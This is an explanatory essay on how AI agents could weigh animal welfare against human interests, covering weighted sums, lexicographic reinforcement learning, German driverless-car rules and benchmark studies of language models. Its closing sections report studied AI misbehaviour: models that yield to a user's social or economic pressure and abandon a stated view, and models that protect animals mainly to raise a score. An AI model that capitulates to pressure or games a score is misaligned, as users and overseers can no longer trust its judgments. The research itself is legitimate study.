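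The agent switches from cage to barn at a weight of 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 0.017, and from barn to free-range at 9.5 ÷ 25, or 0.38. A designer who knows the scores can therefore predict every purchase. The method also suits reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. A weighted sum combines two goals into the single number that this training requires.

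The designer can set the weight exactly, but she has to estimate the scores. If her data understate every hen's suffering by half, a weight of 0.02 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 with accurate data, and the agent buys cage eggs instead of barn eggs.

### A ranking with some slack

Researchers have studied ranked goals in reinforcement learning since at least 1998, when Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a method that uses thresholds. The designer states how good the result must be on the most important goal, and the system ignores any improvement beyond that point. With a threshold of 99 for human welfare, cage and barn eggs count as equally good for the cook, so the agent buys barn eggs because those hens suffer less.

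With slack, the designer instead states how far the result may fall below the best available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller willing to arrive up to 20% later than the fastest route allows. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering*, also define slack as a proportion of the best result, although their system sorts data into groups. If the shopping agent has 1% slack on human welfare, it may accept a score as low as 99. It then buys barn eggs, as it would under a tie-breaker with a tolerance band of 1.

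Stating the slack as a percentage only makes sense if the scale has a meaningful zero. Travel time has one, but human welfare has no obvious one. If the designer added 900 to every human score, the differences between the eggs' scores would stay the same, but 1% slack would allow a loss of 10 units and the agent would buy free-range. The designer would do better to state the slack in units of welfare.

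As with a tolerance band, the result depends on whether the slack applies to each order or to a whole series. Reinforcement learning usually optimizes the total reward over many actions. Suppose the agent places 20 orders and may give up 20 units of human welfare in total. Buying barn eggs every time uses 10 units, and upgrading one order to free-range uses another 9.5. The agent would therefore buy free-range eggs once, which it would never do with a limit of 1 unit per order.

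*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a method that trains a system on its most important goal and, more slowly, on the next one. As the system improves on the second goal, its performance on the first may fall only by a small tolerance. Such a tolerance need not be a concession to the lower goal. In the shopping example, the agent would learn to serve the cook and then look for ways to help hens at almost no cost to her.

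The method enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that grows while the cook's score is too low and shrinks when the score is higher than required. The tolerance makes the training work, but it shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the finished agent buys cage eggs. A designer who wants a permanent tolerance band has to stop it from shrinking.

Without a band, small estimation errors can decide which option an exact ranking recommends. If cage and barn eggs were equally good for the cook, but the agent estimated their values at 100.01 and 99.99, it would buy cage eggs because of the error. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports two related faults in the 1998 method. The method introduces a bias that causes particular trouble in deep learning, and it relies on the system learning the true long-term value of each action,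 which nobody can guarantee. Methods that adjust behaviour directly, such as Skalse and colleagues', don't have to learn those values, but they still estimate the system's performance from samples.

### Priorities in writing

Most current chatbots and agents run on large language models, which developers can also train on written principles. A designer might write, "Put the customer first. If two products are about equally good for her, choose the one that causes less suffering to animals." The order of priority is clear, and the agent can apply it to leather shoes as well as eggs. But "about equally good" could mean within 0.1 units or within 10.

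Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, discusses this problem in a post in its newsletter on AI and animal welfare, using the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as an example. The author accepts that such a document can teach a model which principles to consider, but doubts that it can teach how much each should count, and describes developers' ability to convey moral beliefs as "closer to binary". Writing a number into the document might not help, because a model can learn to repeat a statement such as "I give hens a weight of 0.3" without acting on it.

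The post suggests training models on many practical decisions instead. For example, developers could reward a company's purchasing agent for choosing higher-welfare eggs even when they cost more, within reason. The model would then infer a general policy from these cases.

Cases can convey a weight more precisely than words can. If training rewards the agent for choosing barn eggs over cage eggs, only weights above 0.017 fit. If it also rewards the agent for choosing barn over free-range, the weight must be below 0.38. Each further case can narrow the range. But the agent might learn a different pattern that fits the same cases, such as buying whichever eggs have the middle price. In a shop that sells barn, free-range and organic eggs, it would then buy free-range, although an agent using a weight of 0.3 might buy barn.

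Training also needs so many cases that developers would probably need AI systems to write them. As the post points out, people would first have to tell those systems what the cases should teach, so a vague instruction such as "reasonably higher cost" could affect thousands of examples. If developers adopt the approach, the author expects it to work for decisions like those in the training cases, but doesn't know whether it would work for very different ones.

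| Method | What the designer can fix exactly | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The exchange rate between human and animal welfare | The welfare scores |
| Ranking with slack | The order, and the largest human loss the agent may accept | The welfare scores |
| Written priorities | The wording | How large a difference the words refer to, and whether the agent follows them |
| Training on cases | The right answer in each case | The pattern the agent learns |

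### What the agent buys

If the designer can build each scheme as intended, the agent makes these choices:

| Scheme | Setting | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | w = 1 | Free-range |
| Graded status | w = 0.3 | Barn |
| Graded status | w = 0.01 | Cage |
| Priority for all human interests | None | Cage |
| Tie-breaker | No tolerance band | Cage |
| Tie-breaker | Band of 1 unit | Barn |
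| Priority for vital interests | Other interests weighed equally, w = 1 | Free-range |
| Priority for vital interests | Other interests weighed at w = 0.1 | Barn |

The tie-breaker measures its band from the best option for the cook, to avoid cycles.

Priority for vital interests can't settle this choice without a weight, because no choice of eggs would threaten the cook's survival or cause her severe pain. But if the cook were so poor that buying free-range eggs would leave her short of food, her vital interests would rule them out, and at a weight of 1 the agent would buy barn eggs. A person shopping for herself knows when she is in that position, but the agent would need to know her income, her debts and what else she has to eat, or rely on her to tell it.

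### Germany's rule for driverless cars

Germany's official ethical guidelines for driverless cars rank people above animals. A commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, appointed by the transport minister in 2016, wrote them. Rule 7 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) gives human life top priority when an accident is unavoidable. As far as the technology allows, manufacturers must program a car to accept "damage to animals or property" if this prevents personal injury.

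The commission says that when personal injury can be ruled out, protecting highly developed animals should always take priority over simple, calculable damage to property. This ranking comes later in the report, since Rule 7 alone doesn't place animals above property. The commission reasons that animals can feel, so people have a duty to protect them from harm, though not to give them the same status as humans.

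Suppose a car can avoid a dog only by scraping an empty parked van, and nobody would be hurt. The commission's order requires the car to scrape the van, even though the owner has to pay for repairs. If every human interest came first, the car would have to hit the dog. The commission's upper tier is narrow, and below it an animal's safety takes priority over human interests in property. The commission doesn't specify which animals are highly developed, so a programmer would still have to decide about pigeons and hedgehogs.

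The commission was much less willing to rank people against one another. It prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it thought programmers couldn't standardise a choice between one human life and another. It also had doubts about its own ranking of injury over property, because damaging a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damaging the wrong equipment could cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. Similarly, hitting a cow at speed can injure the passengers, which is a reason to avoid the cow even if its own interests count for nothing.

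The words "can be ruled out" bring back the problem of tiny risks to humans. On a strict reading, the dog would almost never count, because braking hard for it slightly raises the chance that another car will hit the vehicle from behind. The commission does accept unavoidable residual risks when it discusses whether to allow driverless cars at all, which suggests a more practical reading, but it gives no figure for how small the risk must be.

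The German government turned part of Rule 7 into law. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. That section requires a driverless car to have a system for avoiding accidents. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. The section doesn't mention animals.

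Section 1e also gives the highest priority only to human life, whereas Rule 7 covers all personal injury. Suppose a car can spare a dog only by braking so hard that a passenger bruises her shoulder. Under Rule 7, the car must hit the dog. Section 1e requires the car to consider the importance of both interests, but it doesn't specify how to weigh a bruise against a dog's life. The government's explanation of the bill favours the passenger, because it cites Rule 7 and requires programmers to consider the commission's points.

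The technical requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a regulation on approving and operating driverless vehicles. A car must detect animals as well as people and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all affected interests and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. The safety of road users, bystanders and passengers has the highest priority, but the specific duty to avoid collisions covers only road users and bystanders. A manufacturer must include a dog in the car's calculations, but the regulation doesn't specify how much weight the dog gets.

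### What robotaxi companies say about animals

If a driverless car fails to detect a cat, it will act as if animals were excluded, whatever ranking its designers chose. Companies that run driverless taxis have mostly talked about detection. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video that the American company Waymo posted of one of its cars braking for a small dog. Braking also protected the children running after the dog, so the video doesn't show what risks the car would take for a dog alone.

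In late 2025 a Waymo car hit a dog in San Francisco, a few weeks after another had killed a cat called KitKat. The Independent reports that the company said it was dedicated to learning from the situation. A passenger said Waymo was also sending staff to look for the dog's owner and offer veterinary help. According to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, the US road safety regulator has recorded at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals since 2021. That figure is little help in judging whether the cars are worse than human drivers, who hit millions of animals a year but also drive much further.

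The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* reports that those collisions killed five animals. The group has asked for a law requiring driverless cars to brake for cats and other small animals. It quotes a 2022 paper, *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, which argues that self-driving technology could greatly reduce animal deaths on the road, but only if designers choose to design for it.

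Animal safety has since become part of the competition between robotaxi companies. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk made the accusation while promoting an update to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night. Better detection matters under every scheme that counts animals, but none of these statements specifies how hard a car may brake to save an animal or how much risk to its passengers it may accept.

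### One setting for millions of orders

When people buy their own eggs, their different views lead to different purchases. Suppose that among a million shoppers, half give hens a weight of 0.01, 30% give them 0.1 and 20% give them 0.5. They buy 500,000 orders of cage eggs, 300,000 of barn eggs and 200,000 of free-range eggs. If they all hand their shopping to agents with the same setting, every order is the same:

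| Who chooses | Human welfare lost compared with cage eggs | Hen welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The shoppers | 2.15 million | −40 million |
| Agents with a weight of 0.01 | 0 | −60 million |
| Agents with a weight of 0.3 | 0.5 million | −30 million |

With a weight of 0.3, the agents produce better results for both people and hens than the shoppers did. Shoppers who bought free-range eggs gave up 9.5 units more than they would have for barn eggs but spared the hens only 25 more units. Shoppers who bought cage eggs could have spared the hens 30 units by giving up half a unit.

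Small mistakes also do much more harm when agents share a setting. The agents buy barn eggs at a weight of 0.017 and cage eggs at 0.016, so the hens would lose 30 million units if the weight were rounded the wrong way. When a single shopper makes the same mistake, the hens lose 30 units, and another shopper may make the opposite mistake.

The designer could let each customer choose a weight, which would respect their different views. But she would still have to choose a default, and customers who never open the settings would all get the same eggs.

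Suppliers can also learn how a widely used agent decides. Suppose the agent uses a tolerance band of 1, and a cage-egg farmer cuts his price enough to raise the cook's score from 100 to 100.6. Barn eggs are now 1.1 units below the best option, so the agent rules them out and buys the cage eggs. If the agent instead used a weight of 0.3, the farmer would have to raise the score by more than 8.5 units to win the order. But a weight close to a switching point is no harder to exploit than the band. At a weight of 0.017, raising the score by about 0.01 would be enough.

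### Convenience and profit

Giving priority to human interests can favour whoever runs the agent. Suppose a supermarket provides the agent and earns more on cage eggs, and the designer counts the extra profit as 2 units of human welfare. This raises the human score for cage eggs to 102. An agent with a tolerance band of 1 stops buying barn eggs, because they now score 2.5 units below cage eggs. An agent that gives animals a weight of 0.3 still buys barn eggs, but the weight below which it would switch to cage eggs rises from 0.017 to 0.083.

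If the supermarket instead earned an extra 13 units on free-range eggs, every scheme in the earlier table, including the exact tie-breaker, would recommend them, but the hens would benefit only because the supermarket earned more.

Shareholders are people, so a designer can't exclude profit just by giving human interests priority. She could argue that a little extra profit adds less to a shareholder's welfare than the same money would add to a poor customer's. Or she could limit the upper tier to vital interests, so that ordinary profits and small conveniences get no priority. The supermarket would then have a reason to call low prices vital to its customers, and they are vital to some of them.

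An exact ranking of all human interests may even stop the agent from consulting its user. Asking the cook whether she would pay slightly more for barn eggs takes a few seconds of her time, so under such a ranking the agent shouldn't ask if she gains nothing from the question. The designer could avoid this by counting the cook's interest in deciding for herself, but would then have to give that interest a value too.

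The agent could instead satisfy the cook's preferences and give the hens no separate score. It would then buy barn eggs if she cared enough about hens and cage eggs if she didn't. Moret reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that it would be hard to justify building a system that cared about animals more than people do.

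Moret replies by asking us to imagine a powerful AI system that served only the considered wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else would count only as far as the executive cared about them, and few people would accept that even if the executive seemed kind. Moret thinks animals would be even worse off under a system that served only human wishes, because people generally care less about animals than about other people, as factory farming shows.

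The comparison is weaker for a shopping agent, because customers are entitled to make many decisions about their own money. But if the agent follows only its user's preferences, the hens' treatment still depends entirely on whether she cares about them.

### Mistakes in the weight

A designer who uses a weight could choose the wrong one. The figures below show how much value each order would lose compared with the best choice, in units of human welfare:

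| Weight the agent uses | If the right weight is 0.01 | If it is 0.3 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (buys cage) | 0 | 8.5 | 45 |
| 0.3 (buys barn) | 0.2 | 0 | 15.5 |
| 1 (buys free-range) | 9.45 | 2 | 0 |

If the right weight is either 0.01 or 0.3, barn eggs are the safer choice, because wrongly buying them loses only 0.2 units per order, while wrongly buying cage eggs loses 8.5. Over 10 million orders, the losses would be 2 million and 85 million units. An agent that follows an exact ranking instead of a weight also buys cage eggs, so its loss is the same as if the designer had chosen 0.01.

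If all three weights are equally likely to be right, their average is about 0.44, which favours free-range eggs. But this calculation fixes the human weight at 1 and varies the hen's. If the designer fixes the hen's weight at 1 instead, the possible human weights are 100, 3.33 and 1, which average about 35. A hen then counts for about 0.029 of a person, and the agent should buy barn eggs. The designer's uncertainty is the same in both calculations, so she needs a reason to fix one weight rather than the other.

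Uncertainty about hens' capacity for welfare adds to the problem. The Anima International post cites an estimate by the author's colleague Vasco Grilo that a human's capacity is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's, after adjusting for the chance that each is sentient. For pigs, the post reports a 90% range from the research organisation Rethink Priorities of 0.005 to 1.031 times a human's capacity, with a median of 0.515. These figures are for capacity, not status, and errors in the two multiply. Suppose the hen scores of −60, −30 and −5 assumed that hens have the same capacity as people. If hens have only a hundredth of it, an agent with a status weight of 0.3 should buy cage eggs, because 0.3 × 0.01 is 0.003, well below the switching point of 0.017.

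### Changing the ranking later

Suppose new research shows that hens on all three kinds of farm suffer ten times as much as people thought. If the agent gives hens a weight of 0.01, it switches from cage eggs to barn eggs. Under an exact ranking, it keeps buying cage eggs as long as they are even slightly better for the cook. No discovery about hens can change that, so someone would have to replace the ranking to make the agent switch.

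A developer can easily change a number in an ordinary shopping program, but to change a ranking trained into a language model, she may have to retrain the model and then check that its behaviour has changed. The German bill provided for a review of its rules after the end of 2023. A developer can schedule a review too, but she can't update copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

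The Anima International post considers how much of an AI system's ethics to fix in advance, given that such systems may one day reason better than people. Forcing a system to keep our present conclusions could do enormous harm if any sufficiently intelligent system would discover the same moral truths. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect its conclusions to be better than ours. The author would fix broad values such as compassion and fairness and leave the difficult quantitative questions to more capable systems, but is unsure where to draw the line between the two. The author is more than 98% confident that giving animals almost no weight is a mistake, but only about 85% confident that an AI system should aim to reduce suffering and increase happiness.

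On that approach, a permanent ranking of every human interest above every animal interest is a poor candidate, because it settles one of the most disputed questions in advance. Its defenders could answer that a fixed ranking protects people, because a system that can revise its moral weights might eventually decide that a very large number of animals matters more than a human life, and its owners might not be able to stop it from acting on that.

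Designers can lower a weight as well as raise it. If barn eggs became more expensive, a supermarket could reduce the hens' weight from 0.02 to 0.01 without telling its customers, who would see only that their eggs had become cheaper. The designer could publish the weight and let outsiders test the agent's purchases, which would at least reveal the change.

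## How people and current AI systems weigh animals against humans

A shopper can find out how her AI agent weighs hens by changing the options she gives it and noting when its choice changes. Psychologists test people in much the same way. The most useful changes are increasing the number of animals and increasing how much people would have to give up, because the schemes imply different responses to them.

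### Telling the schemes apart

Suppose an agent can pay to spare hens a painful journey. If it will pay up to €1 for one hen and up to €10 for ten, it is applying a weight. If it will pay up to €1 however many hens there are, it is using a tie-breaker with a tolerance band. If it spares hens only when doing so is free, it is using an exact tie-breaker or putting every human interest first, which are equivalent. If it ignores the hens even then, it is excluding them.

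Giving priority to vital interests looks the same as giving animals' interests a weight when humans stand to lose only money. To tell the two apart, the tester has to set a human life against the hens and see whether any number of hens changes the choice.

| Scheme | Spares animals when it is free? | Spares them at a cost to people? | Does the number of animals matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Only by chance | No | No |
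| Exact tie-breaker, or priority for all human interests | Yes | No | No |
| Tie-breaker with a tolerance band | Yes | Up to a fixed limit | No |
| Graded status | Yes | Up to a limit | Yes, the limit rises with the number |
| Priority for vital interests | Yes | Up to a limit, but never at the cost of a life | Only when no vital interest is at stake |

A low weight is hard to distinguish from a lexical rule, since a tester can try only a limited number of animals. Suppose someone saves one person rather than 100 dogs. If the person would lose 1,000 units of welfare by dying and each dog would lose 50, the dogs would lose 5,000 in total. The choice fits both a lexical rule and any status weight for dogs below 0.2.

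Someone who gave animals an exact weight relative to humans would pay every time the price was below a certain level and never when it was above. People and AI systems are less consistent, so testers usually look for a gradual change in how often subjects pay as the price rises.

### Killing some to save more

In 2021, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and co-authors published ten studies on harming a few individuals to save many. The studies had 4,662 participants in total, mostly Americans who took part online. Kahane and Caviola summarise the studies.

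One of these was the vaccine study described earlier, in which saving a hundred individuals from a virus means killing ten of the same species. The 918 participants were also asked how many lives the vaccine would have to save to make killing the ten right. Some said that no number would be enough, and the rest gave a figure.

| Species | No number would be enough | Average number among the rest |
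|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 201 |
| Pandas | 34% | 64 |
| Dogs | 36% | 60 |
| Squirrels | 39% | 59 |
| Chimpanzees | 30% | 53 |
| Pigs | 25% | 51 |

People who gave a figure said, on average, that killing ten humans would be acceptable only if it saved about 20 times as many, and killing ten pigs only if it saved about 5 times as many. Under graded rights, a benefit must exceed the harm by some multiple, and these answers would make that multiple about a quarter as large for a pig as for a human. The true gap is probably wider, because the averages leave out people who rejected the killing however many it would save, and far more people did so for humans.

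The differences between species support Kagan's view less well. He tentatively ranks great apes above pigs and dogs, and all of them above squirrels, but more people refused outright to sacrifice squirrels than chimpanzees. These differences are small, though, and each participant judged only one species.

The weaker constraints that people accept for animals support the idea of graded rights. Kahane and Caviola point out that this finding doesn't directly support Kagan's other claim, that the same pain matters more in a person than in an animal, because nobody in these studies had to compare equal pains.

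People might be more willing to sacrifice animals than humans because they object less to harming an animal, or because they care more about the total number saved when animals are involved. A study of 124 people used a technique called process dissociation to estimate the two motives separately. The aversion to harm was weaker for animals than for humans by more than one standard deviation, while the desire to save the larger number did not differ significantly.

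In the original paper, Faber and colleagues attribute the weaker aversion partly to a belief that animals suffer less than people and have lower cognitive capacities. To the extent that participants thought a pig would suffer less, they were adjusting for its capacity for welfare. A status weight would be a further reduction after that adjustment, so the gap between humans and pigs doesn't directly measure a difference in status.

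Part of the reluctance to sacrifice some animals to save more may have nothing to do with animals. In a study of 603 people, some participants judged whether to destroy ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. On a scale where 7 means absolutely right, the average was 5.83 for objects, 4.70 for animals and 3.28 for humans. Kahane and Caviola take the score for objects as evidence of extremely weak constraints even on harming objects. But a chair has no interests, so some people may just dislike destroying things or avoid the end of the scale. If so, only the gap of about 1.1 points between animals and objects reflects concern for animals.

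### Human lives against pigs' lives

The virus dilemma never sets humans against animals. Another of the studies did, by asking whether it would be right to kill ten individuals to save a hundred. These are the shares who said yes:

| | To save 100 humans | To save 100 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans | 51% | 4% |
| Kill 10 pigs | 84% | 80% |

At these numbers, a weight could explain nearly all the answers. Answers to the follow-up question, which asked whether any number would be enough, are better evidence for lexical priority. About 84% ruled out killing ten humans to save any number of pigs, and about 47% ruled it out to save any number of humans. The same people answered both questions, so at least 37% must have rejected the trade for pigs but accepted it for enough humans. Lexical priority for human life can explain their answers, but a general ban on killing can't.

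However, people give up nothing by saying "never" in a survey, and some of these respondents may not have pictured a billion pigs. Their answers are also about human lives, so they don't show that people put a cheaper dinner above any number of chickens.

The wording matters too. When participants read the story about the virus, 65% said that no number of people saved could justify killing ten, compared with 47% when the question was abstract. The two studies had different participants, but Kahane and Caviola also suspect that a vivid story provokes a stronger reaction than a bare description.

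In one study, researchers told 208 students at the University of Oxford about a fictional project that would conduct painful experiments on 50 healthy subjects to develop a medicine for thousands of the same species. Some students heard that the subjects were human infants, and others that they were young pigs. The students, who didn't know the project was fictional, could give part of their £3 payment to a group campaigning against it and could write arguments for the campaign to use.

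On average, students gave 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs. In the infant condition, 38% wrote arguments, compared with 19% in the pig condition. If students had put every human interest first and got nothing out of giving, they would have kept their money in the pig condition. But dividing 21 by 52 doesn't give a pig's status weight, because the medicine would have helped thousands of pigs, and a student who was only adding up animal welfare might have supported the project. The donations are better evidence that some people will pay to stop others from harming pigs, even when the harm would benefit more pigs.

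### Asking language models

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave language models some of the tests that psychologists had used on people. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, and asked each model every question 50 times.

One test was a questionnaire with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to." Answers ran from 1 to 7, and higher scores indicated more speciesist attitudes. A sample of 1,122 Americans had averaged about 3.6. Every model scored lower, from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

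The models answered quite differently in a rescue test. Two boats are sinking, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs, and there is time to save only one. The models nearly always chose to save a single human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. They favoured humans more strongly than the 224 American adults who had taken the test, and much more strongly than 249 children aged five to nine.

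These results are compatible, because someone who gives priority to vital interests can oppose torturing chimpanzees and still put human life first. The boat test doesn't establish that the models follow such a priority rule, though, because it stops at 100 animals. A model that gave dogs a status weight of 0.1 would also save the human over 100 dogs, if a dog has much less to lose by dying than a human does.

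A third test suggests that species isn't the main factor in the models' choices. In this test, a human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one. When the description gave them equal cognitive capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, which meant that saving either was equally right. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two stayed at the midpoint. The 296 people who had taken this test favoured the human every time.

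A lexical rule that puts all humans above all animals therefore fits these models poorly. Graded status based on mental capacity fits them better, as does VanDeVeer's two-factor view. People seem to count being human in itself, but a choice between one human and one chimpanzee can't show how much, since someone who gave the chimpanzee 0.99 of the human's weight would still choose the human.

Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that mentioning cognitive capacity may have prompted the models to use it. Nobody has checked whether mentioning an obviously irrelevant trait would have had the same effect. The questions had also appeared in published research, so they may have been in the models' training data.

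SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements from the same project, tests whether models recognize speciesist statements and whether they judge them morally wrong. A typical statement praises a new pigskin jacket. On average, seventeen models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat. A weighted sum of human and animal interests could produce that gap, because food usually matters more to people than fur does. But the models were also following Western custom, and in a smaller test custom seemed to matter more. Four models almost always refused to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating cats, dogs or dolphins, but usually continued the same sentences about pigs, cows or chickens. Kagan's illustrative ranking puts pigs and dogs on the same level.

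### Booking a bullfight

A model's survey answers may differ from its behavior when it can spend someone's money. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*. A customer asks for an experience in a particular city without mentioning animals, and the agent searches a list of six to eight options and books one. In Seville, for example, two of the seven options are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The other five, such as a flamenco show, harm no animals.

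An agent that booked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at 19% each, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 21%. The other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) scored between 23% and 40%.

This comes close to testing the tie-breaker, because the customer didn't ask for harm to animals and the list always contains a harmless outing. But the options aren't really tied, because the researchers wrote each harmful option to be the best match for the customer's request. A customer who wants "authentic Sevillano cultural spectacle" may well enjoy the bullfight more than a rooftop tour, and an agent with an exact tie-breaker should then book the bullfight. The low scores are evidence against a wide tolerance band or a substantial weight for animals, but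 they don't show whether the models would choose the harmless option in a true tie.

The researchers controlled for price by rearranging the prices in one version of each scenario so that the harmful option had no cost advantage. In other versions, they rearranged the ratings or reversed the list. The harmful option remained the best match in every version. Nobody has yet given human travel agents the same requests, so it is unclear whether a person would do better.

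A model might also give weight to bulls' welfare in general but fail to consider it while booking. To test this, Brazilek and colleagues changed the agent's instructions to say it worked for a company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places. The new instructions didn't mention bullfights or any other activity. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%.

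The models can evidently recognise the harm once their instructions mention it. But following the company's values also serves a human interest, because an employer wants its staff to act on them. An agent that itself gives animals no weight could still avoid the bullfight to please the company, just as a shopping agent might buy barn eggs only because the cook cares about hens.

### Paying fuel to spare a pig

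A more recent test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), specifies how much fuel it takes to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without losing fuel or swerve, which usually takes 2 units. In the paper's example, the tractor starts with 208 units. About 22% of detours take no extra fuel, so they are closer to a true tie than the bullfight is. Hitting a rock uses 10 units of fuel and damages the tractor, and the models avoided nearly all the rocks, which shows that they responded to the penalties.

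The models' instructions came in two versions. One told them that the crew's score depended on deliveries, teamwork and their own morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. These are the shares of encounters in which each model drove over the animal:

| Model | Morality in the instructions | Morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
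| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o mini drove over 162 of the 164 animals it met, even when its instructions included morality. If about a fifth of its detours required no sacrifice, it killed nearly every animal it could have spared without one. This behavior fits exclusion and violates even an exact tie-breaker. Three other models drove over every animal once the instructions left morality out.

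When the instructions mentioned morality, most models used fuel to spare animals, so they were not following an exact tie-breaker rule that counts fuel as a human benefit. The researchers then varied the fuel needed to swerve to test whether the models were weighing animals against it. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra became slightly less willing to swerve as the amount rose, but still spared about 95% of animals at the highest level. Four of the six models tested responded clearly to the amount of fuel required.

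A rising price should have this effect under a weight, but it could also have it under a tolerance band whose width varies between decisions. Telling the two apart requires varying the number of animals, and each of these decisions concerned only one. The boat scenarios do vary the number of animals, but they always put a human life on the other side. A better test would vary both the price and the number of animals. Under a weight, a model that will pay 2 units for one pig should pay 8 units for four.

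The trade-off was also rather artificial, because the tractors never ran out of fuel, so a model could swerve around every animal and still bring in the harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all the animals and delivered the most crops. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if sparing a pig meant a real loss for the farmer.

Hay bales are a useful comparison because they have no interests and driving over them did not damage the tractor. Most of the models that spared animals flattened the bales. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided 99% of both the bales and the animals, and gave the same sort of reason for both in its messages. It may have been protecting everything in the field, so its low kill rate is weak evidence of how much it values a pig.

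All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by margins of 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and wild boars fared worse than pigs. Here too the choices may reflect a human interest, since pigs are the farmer's property. The models may also have treated some wild animals as pests.

### How much the wording matters

The tractor test originally gave the models a short section on the controls, which didn't mention animals by name but explained that driving over most things carried no penalty. Removing that section cut Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 18% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 39% to 4%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini, so the content made the difference. It is hard to say that either model has a single weight for animals if a few lines about driving can change its behaviour this much.

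Reasoning had a large effect too. When the instructions mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5% of animals if it could reason before answering and 94.3% if it couldn't. Telling the model that animals were part of the score brought its kill rate below 1%. This suggests that the models hadn't already inferred what the researchers were measuring, but also that they will protect animals to improve a score.

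The share of animals that Claude Opus 4.8 drove over was steadier, at 0.6% for every level of reasoning. Brazilek and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Opus 5 but left it out of the results because a content filter blocked its answers in more than a quarter of its encounters with animals.

A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Brazilek and colleagues report that, of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst as a driver. The travel test depends on whether a model identifies a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the tractor test names the animal and states the trade-off.

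### Arguing with a model

A model that starts by defending an animal may also give way when a user argues with it. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* with 1,088 conversations per model. Each conversation begins with an ordinary question, such as one about a collar that sprays a barking dog with citrus. The user then asks directly about the animal's welfare and pushes back three times.

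The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it kept its position. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76, GPT-5.5 0.66, DeepSeek V4 0.51, Llama 3.3 70B 0.42, Mistral Small 0.39, Grok 4.3 0.35 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.31.

A model isn't always wrong to yield to a user's objection. If the user says that stricter standards would ruin farmers, she has raised a harm to people that a weighted sum should include. If she says that most people don't worry about such things, she hasn't added any human or animal interest to weigh, so the model has no reason under any of the schemes to change its verdict. Models yielded most to these two kinds of pressure, economic and social, so at least some of the time they were deferring to the user rather than reweighing the interests.

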